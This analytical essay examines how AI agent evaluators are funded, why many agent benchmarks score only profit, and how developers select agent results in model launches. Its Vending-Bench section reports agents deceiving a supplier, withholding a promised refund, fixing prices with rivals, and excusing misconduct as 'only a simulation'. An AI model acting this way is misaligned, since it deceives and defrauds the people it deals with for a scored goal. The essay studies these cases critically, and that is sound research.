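Sage needs less from developers than many evaluators do because it waits until a model is publicly released, so it doesn't rely on early access that a company could withhold or withdraw. This probably gives it more freedom than any written policy would. The posts AI Village lists include one on "Errors, hallucinations, and lies" and another on the "drama and dysfunction" of two of Google's Gemini models. Google could not easily punish Sage for the second post without refusing it a product that anyone else can buy.

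Prices still limit what Sage can do. The Village's bill was around $10,000 a month in June 2026, when the agents worked four hours a day. The staff doubled the hours in July, so the bill has probably risen. AI Village's updated FAQ still gives the old cost, but it also still mentions a 20-hour week.

Developers can ease this problem with credits, which let an evaluator use their models for free. In 2025 Sage told donors that running the Village around the clock would cost another $500,000 a year, and that "research credits from model providers" could cover it. Added to the smallest budget, credits on that scale would have made up more than a third of Sage's resources. Sage asked readers to put it in touch with developers, but listed none among its funders at the time. There is no public sign that developers provided this help or attached conditions to it.

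Credits could affect the work even if they came without conditions. If one company's models are free and another's are expensive, the free ones are likely to be run for more hours, and so to produce more results, both impressive and embarrassing. Staff might also hesitate to publish a harsh post shortly before the credits were due for renewal. Outsiders would find this hesitation very hard to detect because it leaves no written record.

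Developers also have control through their terms of use, which some safety tests might breach. One of the projects suggested to MATS applicants involves agents "jailbreaking" one another (persuading a model to break its safety rules). The designs must be "non-adversarial toward the agents", but MATS gives no reason for this condition. It may reflect concern for the agents or a wish for natural behaviour, so it isn't good evidence of pressure from a developer.

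Developers also decide when a model stops being available. Binksmith says that agents sometimes leave the Village because the company that made them has shut the model down. This is a loss for a project that wants to watch a group develop over years, and it makes old results harder to check. Someone could test whether the 2025 models were worse at fundraising by running them again under the 2026 rules, but only while their developers kept them available. Retiring a model can make an experiment impossible to repeat, even when the company has an ordinary reason for doing so, such as freeing up computers.

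Models that anyone can download partly reduce this dependence. The Village has included two from China, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and an evaluator with its own hardware could keep using such models for as long as it liked. But they don't help with questions about the most capable agents, which their developers still control.

### Policies at METR, Princeton and elsewhere

METR works much more closely with developers than Sage does, and some of its staff now work inside Anthropic. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post (*elizabethbarnes's quick takes*) that METR was then open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely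 not immune from conflicting incentives".

METR has kept one of the incentives that Barnes mentioned. It uses "significant free tokens" from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for a model. METR therefore gets something of value from the companies it assesses, even though it refuses their cash. It discloses the free tokens but doesn't state their value in its account of its funding.

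METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover matters such as nonpublic model access, relations with developers and funding. An evaluator that handles companies' secrets needs rules like these, but they mean that a reader who finds no public evidence of an arrangement can't conclude that there isn't one.

Nonprofits can put a dollar value on free model access. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex that OpenAI donated in March 2026 as a non-cash donation worth $120,000. Readers can compare such a figure with the rest of an organisation's income to judge how much the gift matters.

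Princeton University's SAgE (Science of Agent Evaluation) group is not connected to the charity Sage. Its members include Peter Kirgis, who co-wrote the CRUX paper. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton bodies fund the group, which also thanks OpenAI and Google for credits to evaluate their models. SAgE runs a public leaderboard that compares agents on cost as well as performance, so two of the companies with most at stake in such rankings help to pay for the testing.

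Standard tests leave less room for favouritism than open-ended experiments because they score every model the same way. The credits are more likely to influence which models the group can afford to test, and how many times. A university group also has some support that doesn't depend on any developer, and SAgE has used its independence to publish several critiques of how the industry tests agents.

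Another solution is for a grant-maker to pay for the computing. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 as a "compute budget". Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, can use such money to buy model access without owing a developer anything. But this makes it more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which has given it at least $34.6 million since March 2025.

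Developers and philanthropists can also pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, partly for independent evaluations, financed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Pooling makes it harder for any one company to reward or punish an evaluator, but it protects evaluators less against interests the companies share, such as avoiding research that might lead to stricter regulation.

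The same few philanthropic funders support several of these groups. Coefficient Giving supports SAgE and Epoch AI and has supported Sage. Tallinn contributed to the pooled fund, and the 2025 round that supported Sage also included a recommendation of $548,000 for METR. If these funders overlook the same kind of work, the groups they support have few other sources of money for it and may learn not to propose it.

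Some of the philanthropists have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Good Ventures, and Eric Schmidt, co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR and SAgE. If they still hold shares, they could gain from a flattering test of Claude or an alarming one of a rival's model. No public evidence suggests that any of them has used a grant for this purpose, and the Village's posts don't consistently favour Anthropic. The staff named Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best performer of the first fundraiser, but in September 2025 they reported that OpenAI had the most polite, cheerful and eloquent model.

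## Why so many experiments ask agents to make money

The agents in Project Vend, Andon Market, the Stockholm café, the Bottleneck Labs trial and Make Me a Million-Bench all had to make money, while the AI Village sets its agents many kinds of goals. Simulations also tend to focus on making money. *AutoVend* (2026), which proposes a new vending test, lists six earlier benchmarks in which an agent runs anything from one vending machine to four online stores with a shared warehouse. All six score the agent mainly by its financial results.

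The choice of task and measure limits what an experiment can find. Having an agent run a shop may show whether it can plan, haggle and keep track of stock, but not whether it can help someone fill in a benefits form. An organiser who looks only at the final balance won't learn how the agent treated its customers, even if the logs record it.

### Inside Vending-Bench

Project Vend grew out of Andon Labs' simulated business, which *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with 12 slots. It can search the web, send email, take notes, and check its stock and bank balance. Since it can't touch the machine, it sends written instructions to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker and fills the slots, sets the prices and collects the cash.

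To buy stock, the agent looks up popular products and emails wholesalers. A language model writes the replies using facts about the real wholesaler, and the goods arrive a few simulated days later. Many runs went wrong when the agent assumed, on the morning of the promised date, that an order had already arrived. It failed to stock the machine and treated this as a crisis, when it only had to wait until later in the day.

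The customers are an equation. For each product, a language model makes up a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, meaning how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Each day's sales are then roughly:

sales = normal sales × price effect × calendar and weather effect × variety effect

The software adds random noise and caps sales at the available stock. A good range of products helps, but too many can cut sales by up to half.

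Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model gets five runs.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Based on its real vending machines, Andon Labs added suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Only the money in the bank at the end counts toward the score, not unsold stock. The company also made the scoring rule clearer, so that agents "know exactly what to optimize for". In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

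### Why money

Money is easy to count, and nobody has to judge whether the agent did well. In *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of an interview with Andon Labs' founders, Petersson recommends abandoning percentage scores to "just go straight for dollars". Unlike a percentage, a bank balance has no fixed maximum, although one vending machine can sell only so much in a year.

A shop is also simple to run. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, traces the idea to 2024, when he and his co-founder wanted to test whether an agent could keep making sensible decisions over a long period. Ordering, pricing and restocking are easy, so an agent that fails has probably lost track of what it was doing. One person with no preparation tried the original simulation for five hours and finished with $844, more than the average for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's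 o3-mini.

Backlund and Petersson's safety argument is that an AI would need to acquire capital in many hypothetical scenarios where it becomes dangerous. It could use the money to rent computers or pay people, for example. They also admit that developers might train their models to do well on the test, which would strengthen the ability it is supposed to warn about. Kokotajlo's critics made the same objection to the AI Village.

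A high score can therefore be good or bad news. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model, lists the Vending-Bench 2 result among the model's capabilities. About ninety pages later, in the chapter on whether the model behaves as intended, it describes how the agent got that result.

Only the safety argument requires the task to be about money. A simulated food bank would also involve simple decisions about stock and deliveries, and software could count the households it served. Andon Labs' founders may have preferred a shop because everyone understands one, because businesses are likely customers for agents, or because it was the first thing they thought of. Their published reasons are good but don't rule out a commercial motive.

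### What the balance leaves out

The original results show that a business's interests can differ from its customers'. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sold 473 items on average, against 344 for the human player, but it ended with only $582 because it charged too little. Customers would presumably have been happy to get more goods at lower prices, but those prices reduced the agent's score.

An agent could even score higher by giving up. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476, having lost little except the daily fee. GPT-4o sold 258 items on average and finished with $335. In Vending-Bench 2, a year of fees comes to $730, so an idle agent would go bankrupt.

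Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, but only one of its five runs went well, and it sold nothing in the other four. *AutoVend* reports that some newer benchmarks also track an agent's progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions, because it is hard to tell from a final total why an agent succeeded or failed.

The balance also excludes the costs of labour and of running the model. In the original simulation, using the stand-in worker took up the agent's time, but the agent paid it no wages. Andon Labs plots the cost of running the model separately.

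The largest omission from an agent's balance is how the agent made its money. A discount raises the balance by the same amount whether the agent lied to the supplier or bargained honestly. If the agent promises a refund and doesn't pay, it keeps the money.

### "Do whatever it takes"

Claude Opus 4.6 did both in early 2026, while setting a record average of $8,017.59. Its instructions included "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' post on the results. Claude World calls this the agent's only instruction, but the prompt on Andon Labs' website runs to several paragraphs. The prompt also states that the agent's bank balance is the sole criterion, and the part Anthropic quotes says the agent is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits".

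The agent promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay it. At the end of the year it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. It got a 40% price cut from one supplier after falsely saying that it bought from nobody else. In the competitive version, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When one rival ran short of stock, the agent sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%.

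Some of this is ordinary hard bargaining, since a business is allowed to charge a desperate competitor a high price. But fixing prices with competitors is a crime in the United States, and lying to customers about refunds could be fraud.

It is less clear what the conduct shows about the model, because the prompt and the score both encouraged it. According to Claude World, Andon Labs was not especially worried, since the conduct was simulated, but it saw a possible safety problem as developers increasingly train models to achieve goals. Anthropic called the wording "unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization" and said it was not certain what role the wording had played. It advised developers to be more careful with such prompts with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models.

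The prompt alone can't explain the cheating, because other models behaved better on the same benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejecting collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but Andon Labs found none of the other deceptions. Petersson told Sources that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round of the competitive version by charging less, so an agent could do well without cheating.

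Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives reasons other than honesty for the drop. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

Comparisons between models also depend on few runs. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in other business simulations the company ran internally, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test).

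Another difficulty is that the models often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better. But Fable 5 did not excuse all misconduct on these grounds. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, and it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead with it.

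The results are good evidence that some models will lie and collude when told to maximise a single number, which matters because a careless business owner might write such a prompt. They are much weaker evidence that the same models would cheat under ordinary instructions. Andon Labs could test this by running the same model in the same simulation with three prompts: the current one, one that asks for a profitable business, and one that asks for a profitable business that keeps its promises and obeys the law.

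Project Vend hints at what the middle version might produce. The published part of its prompt told Claude to "generate profits", according to Anthropic, and the agent's main fault was giving too much away. But the model was older and real people kept asking it for discounts, so the softer wording may have played no part in that.

### Other aims, and Project Deal

Charitable tasks don't always produce better measures. The AI Village's two fundraisers were for good causes, but their main result was still a sum of money, which depended heavily on how many people were watching. Counting can work well for some public services. When Anthropic's agents looked for security flaws in Firefox, for example, engineers could check whether each flaw was real. An agent that advised tenants or tutored children would be harder to assess, because someone would have to find out whether the advice was right or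 the children had learned anything.

A commercial experiment can also test more than profit. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Kevin Troy and three colleagues set up a marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. They wanted to know whether agents could work out what people wanted and make deals that would satisfy them, and whether stronger models would gain an advantage.

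Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated over Slack without consulting anyone. The team ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus versions led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

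For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which are noticeable differences given the median price of $12. But people rated the two models' deals equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three.

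Project Deal is much closer than Project Vend to what economists call a field experiment, because the team assigned the models at random and could compare the results. The team also asked the people affected what they thought, which is impossible in Vending-Bench because its customers are simulated. The main finding was that people with weaker agents might lose out without realising it.

That warning is also a reason to pay for a better model, and Anthropic sells both of the models it compared. This doesn't make the finding wrong, and nothing suggests that the team chose the question to sell Opus. But the experiment included no rival company's model and no market in which employees haggled for themselves, and an independent group might have wanted both comparisons. Without the second, the experiment can't show whether agents got anyone a better deal than they could have got alone. The volunteers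 were Anthropic employees, who are probably more willing than most people to let Claude spend their money.

### Do sponsors choose the questions?

Drug companies make similar choices. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is run honestly, a doctor may not learn from it which company's drug to prescribe.

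This influence on the agenda is separate from the funding effect on results. A 2018 scoping review by Fabbri and colleagues, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, examined studies of how companies affect which topics researchers choose. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol industry funding, cites the review as evidence that industry money can move whole fields towards topics that serve commercial interests instead of public health.

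Another study by Fabbri's team shows how this might work. Of the food industry-sponsored research projects it covered, 40% concerned physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food. Lack of exercise does cause ill health, so the projects on physical activity could all be sound. But someone who read only industry-sponsored research might underestimate the importance of diet.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether ties to industry have skewed university research. Many of those studies relied on surveys and interviews, but researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

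The best-known study of industry funding in AI research is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It covers computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a big technology company. The number rises to 32 if past jobs and student funding are included. Of 17 opinion articles on AI's social impact in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had an author with a financial tie to one of these companies.

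The same paper found that 48 of the 83 professors who worked on any kind of AI and whose funding was known had received such money. That is also 58%, so the figure does not set ethics researchers apart. More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties and did not test whether the professors with funding studied different questions. They say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence anyone, though they believe the incentives distort research regardless. Their most direct evidence is a leaked Google document instructing scientists to "strike a positive tone", but it concerned Google's own staff rather than professors.

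These findings apply only partly to agent experiments. Evaluators depend on developers for contracts and model access, so they have a reason to choose tasks that developers care about. But the tobacco industry used its money to steer research away from the harm its products did, whereas Anthropic buys tests from Andon Labs and published the resulting findings about lies and price-fixing in its own report on Opus 4.6.

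So far, the money-making trials, from Project Vend to Make Me a Million-Bench, have all come from companies, while the Princeton-led team and the charity Sage have mostly set other goals. Commercial interests could explain this difference, but so could a tendency for people who found companies to be interested in business, and there are too few trials to tell which explanation is right. A better test would copy the food study by listing every public agent experiment and comparing the tasks by source of funding.

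### The case for commercial tasks

Defenders of these tasks can reply that agents will work in business, so people should test them there. Andon Labs expects models to manage entire companies soon. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* suggests that companies should ask what an agent will do when profit is the goal and nobody steps in. These tasks also revealed which models form cartels, something a simulated food bank would not have shown.

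This is a good reason to run commercial tests, but not to score them by money alone. Real shopkeepers who ignore refund requests can lose customers or have payments reversed by the bank, and those who fix prices can go to prison. Opus 4.6 concluded that refusing refunds had been profitable over a whole simulated year, which suggests that the simulated penalties were too light, if there were any. If Andon Labs wants realism, it could increase the penalties for such conduct.

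Andon Labs already reads the logs closely enough to report cartels and unpaid refunds in its blog posts, but the main Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard ranks models only by money. The company could add a column showing the share of promised refunds that each agent paid, which would help business owners see which models earned their money honestly.

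## Agent results in model launches

A developer can also use an agent's score to sell the model behind it. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a launch post for customers and journalists, and often a system card with many more test results. These results become capability advertising when the developer chooses which ones to show in the post or card and the press repeats some of them. The developer or the press can leave out a rival's better result or the conditions that produced the score.

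### From Pokémon to a bank balance

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed how far the model had progressed in the video game *Pokémon Red*. The agent saw the screen, kept notes and pressed buttons through software tools. It beat three of the game's eight gym leaders, whereas the older Claude 3 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the story begins. Anthropic ran the test itself and compared Claude only with earlier Claude models. The result was good evidence of progress, but customers couldn't use it to judge whether another company's model played better.

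Elon Musk's company xAI featured Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, when it launched Grok 4 in a livestream in July 2025. According to R&D World, Grok 4 achieved twice its rivals' net worth in the simulation. Musk joked that xAI only needed a million vending machines to make $4.7 billion a year. R&D World listed the simulation among Grok's "practical applications" and misidentified its maker as "Handle Labs".

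xAI's results were hard to check. Willison could not find them in writing or tell whether they belonged to Grok 4 or to Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI had not yet published a model card, a document much like a system card. Developers normally put their less flattering results in a model card.

Google chose the harder Vending-Bench 2 for its launch of Gemini 3 Pro that November. VentureBeat repeated the score of $5,478.16 and compared it with $573.64 for Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI products, reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 272% higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Google's own table also included a stronger rival, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored $3,839. Gemini 3 Pro beat that model by 43%. These comparisons are all correct, but they give very different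 impressions of Google's lead.

Anthropic took the record in February 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported the model's balance of $8,017.59 and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro's. The same figure appears on Andon Labs' leaderboard, so outsiders could at least confirm that the evaluator endorsed it.

Launch comparisons like these show which model did better, but not how good either was. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, nearly eight times as much as Opus 4.6. It calculated this figure from assumed supplier prices and a well-chosen stock, not from a human player's results. Even so, including it would have given readers a better idea of how much the models could still improve.

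Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.6 included a chart of "long-term coherence" and reported a large gain on a test of finding details in very long documents, with Opus 4.6 scoring 76% against 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet was a reasonable comparison because no earlier Opus model could take in documents of that length. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.6 worse than Opus 4.5 at reasoning over long texts. Both results can be right, since finding a detail and reasoning about it are different skills, and a customer with long contracts to analyse would have wanted to see both.

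### A poor result on page 293

By June 2026, Anthropic had a less impressive vending score to report. It introduced Claude Fable 5 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", but the text of the launch post does not mention the vending machine. It describes success in two games. Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, although earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools, and it reached the final act of the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8.

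Anthropic put that result on page 293 of the system card. It had tested Fable 5 at every effort level, the setting that controls how much a model reasons, and reported the best balance, $5,680.26, describing it as slightly below Opus 4.8's $5,787.43. But Opus 4.8 was well behind the record holder, Opus 4.7, which had averaged $10,936.76. Andon Labs made the comparison with Opus 4.7 in its own post on 9 June, reporting that Fable 5 had trailed it at every effort level. Fable 5 also came last of three models in the competitive version.

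Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor is normal practice, and Anthropic published an unfavorable result that it could have left out. But someone who read only the card would have thought that Fable 5 had narrowly missed Anthropic's best result, when it had made about half as much. The evaluator's separate post corrected that impression.

Andon Labs still publishes results that its customers might not choose to advertise. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5 had made, and finished behind the new models from OpenAI and xAI.

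### Claude Fable 5.2 and paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that human freelancers have already done for pay, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model. It also listed scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

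When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored only 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The center, which helped create the index, had also given these models stronger scaffolding (the software around them), which may explain some of the improvement over earlier models.

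The same caution applies to Fable 5.2, which more than doubled the score of the model it replaced. Anthropic does not say next to its table who ran the test or which scaffold each model used, and refers readers to the system card for its methods. The jump reflects a much better model if all four models used the same scaffold, but if Fable 5.2 had a better one, customers would need that scaffold too to expect the same result.

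Anthropic's table covers 14 tests and includes some that Fable 5.2 did not win. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher rating than Fable 5.2 from head-to-head comparisons of office work.

Gemini has no score on seven of the 14 tests, including the Remote Labor Index. A blank may only mean that nobody had run the test, and testing a rival costs money. Still, "best in the table" is a weaker claim than "best available" when a major competitor is missing half its scores. In three rows about cybersecurity and biology, the figure in Fable 5.2's column belongs to Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved customers can use. Anthropic labels those figures clearly, but a journalist who copied the column without the labels would credit Fable with Mythos's scores.

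### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said in its opening paragraph that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed a score of 62.7% first in its summary.

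Both figures are real results, but they come from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Willison explains that the alternative, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. The test was also cheaper with the adapter, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

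OpenAI had argued for this change before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said that the official set-up had understated the performance of the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of six levels, but Sol solved all six once OpenAI switched on the two settings.

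GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with the adapter, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes as a special test set-up. The model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in that set-up.

| Model | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
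| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not applicable |

Astra was nearly nine points behind Anthropic's model in the standard set-up, though someone who compared OpenAI's 100% with Anthropic's 79% would conclude that it was far ahead. The standard score is therefore the better basis for comparing models. OpenAI's customers may learn more from the adapted score about what they can achieve, since they can use the same settings. Anthropic's model might also do better with software built around its strengths.

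Leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without the adapter, so much of the improvement must have come from the model. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the adapter too much credit ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Still, the adapter added 37 points, and an advertisement should explain a gain that large.

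Safety filters can also change a score. Fable 5's filters block some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that an evaluator could either send a blocked task to the older Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to Opus. If Opus solved half of those, counting them all as failures would lower the score by four percentage points. Sending blocked tasks to Opus is closer to what a customer gets from the whole product, while counting them as failures shows what Fable itself will do.

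### The arithmetic of choosing the best result

A developer can exaggerate its lead without reporting a single false number. Suppose its model is exactly level with a rival on every one of *k* tests, but each measured lead contains some random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*. If the developer chooses one test in advance and reports it, the average lead will be zero. If it runs all *k* tests and reports only the best, the average lead will be:

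overstatement = *s* × *c(k)*

Here *c(k)* is the average of the largest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows with the number of tests because each test is another opportunity to get a high score by chance.

| Tests run | *c(k)* | Average false lead if *s* is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
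| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 14 | 1.70 | 5.1 points |

In real launches, a model is usually better at some things than others, so its best result partly reflects a real strength. Errors may also be correlated, for example if the same habit raises scores on several tests. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors reduces the overstatement by about 30%. Publishing every result would let readers see how unusual the best one was. Rerunning the chosen test and reporting only the new score would remove the bias.

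Picking the most favorable test can't explain Fable 5.2's reported lead of more than 20 points over GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. If we treat the index's 240 projects as a random sample, the standard error of the gap between the two models is about four points. Picking the best of 14 such tests would then add about seven points to the gap on average. A difference in scaffolds would be a more plausible objection.

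Records that only slightly beat earlier results deserve more suspicion. TechRepublic reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a Vending-Bench record of $11,182. That was only $245 more than Opus 4.7 had made. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives margins of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether these margins show the spread between runs or the uncertainty in the average, but either way the record could easily be luck.

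Developers can also choose which settings' results to highlight. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that the model scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools. The older Opus 4.5 had scored 62.3%. Anthropic could have advertised the high-effort score as a small improvement, but it put the lower score, a decline from Opus 4.5, in its main table "to avoid cherry-picking".

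Anthropic turned off Opus 4.6's extended reasoning for BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, because the model scored better without it. The company disclosed this, and a customer could make the same choice, but a rival model would be at a disadvantage if nobody had tuned its settings.

### The case for publishing the scores

Buyers need some way to choose between models, and few can test them all. A business that wants an agent to handle its orders will learn more from how well a model runs a simulated shop for a year than from its score on a school mathematics exam. If developers stopped publishing such results, customers would have to rely even more on slogans and demonstrations.

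A test by another organisation is also usually better evidence than one the developer designed and scored. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 allows a rough comparison. On an in-house finance test graded by Opus 4.8, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 in 74% of comparisons. On a broader test of professional work run by Artificial Analysis, it won 56%. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that the in-house grader was biased, but a customer who saw only the first figure would expect a much bigger improvement.

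An outside test can show a larger improvement in a new model than the developer's own test does. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Anthropic's test put the new model less than one point ahead of Opus 4.8. Databricks, the software company that created the benchmark, found a lead of nearly ten points, though both models scored lower than in Anthropic's test. Anthropic had supplied the documents as text, whereas Databricks had the models read images of the pages.

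An evaluator may also depend on the developer for business, as Andon Labs does, but it has its own reputation to protect and can publish what the developer leaves out. On the day OpenAI announced Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 61 on the firm's main index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. The firm also found that Astra matched Fable 5 on coding tasks at less than half the cost.

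Developers publish some unfavourable comparisons. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI included two independent indices on which Astra trailed Fable 5.1. But the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI may have been hiding a weak score, or it may have moved on to newer tests. Outsiders can't tell which, which is a good reason for developers to say in advance which tests they will report.

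System cards are the best part of this defence, because they include failures that a marketing department would have little reason to mention. But few customers will read hundreds of pages to find them. A developer could easily address this by listing its model's worst results next to its best in the launch post.

### Simulated money and real stories

In both cards with Vending-Bench results, Anthropic warns that the test is "purely simulated", unlike its real-world experiments in Project Vend. The warning is clear, but mentioning Project Vend also reminds readers that Claude has run a real shop, so someone skimming the page could easily think Claude had earned $8,017.59 from real customers.

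Launch posts mix test results and customer stories more freely. In the Fable 5 post, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to update a huge body of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. The post also includes what Anthropic calls "a selection" of comments from early customers. Selection can skew stories as well as test results, and readers have even less information for judging the stories because they don't know how many customers tried the model or how many were disappointed.

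Vellum called Gemini 3 Pro's vending score "arguably the most indicative of practical utility" of all the launch results, although the test involved no real customers. TechRepublic was more careful, noting that Opus 5's result did not prove how the model would behave in a live business. Andon Labs is also wary of its own simulations. On a slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), it wrote that "Models behave differently in simulation" and suggested putting agents in the real world as one solution.

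These examples don't show what most readers believe. A researcher could test this by showing some people a vending score alone and others the same score alongside the story of Project Vend, then asking both groups whether the money was real and whether they would trust the agent with a shop. If the second group made more mistakes, that would suggest the presentation misleads people, whatever the developer intended.

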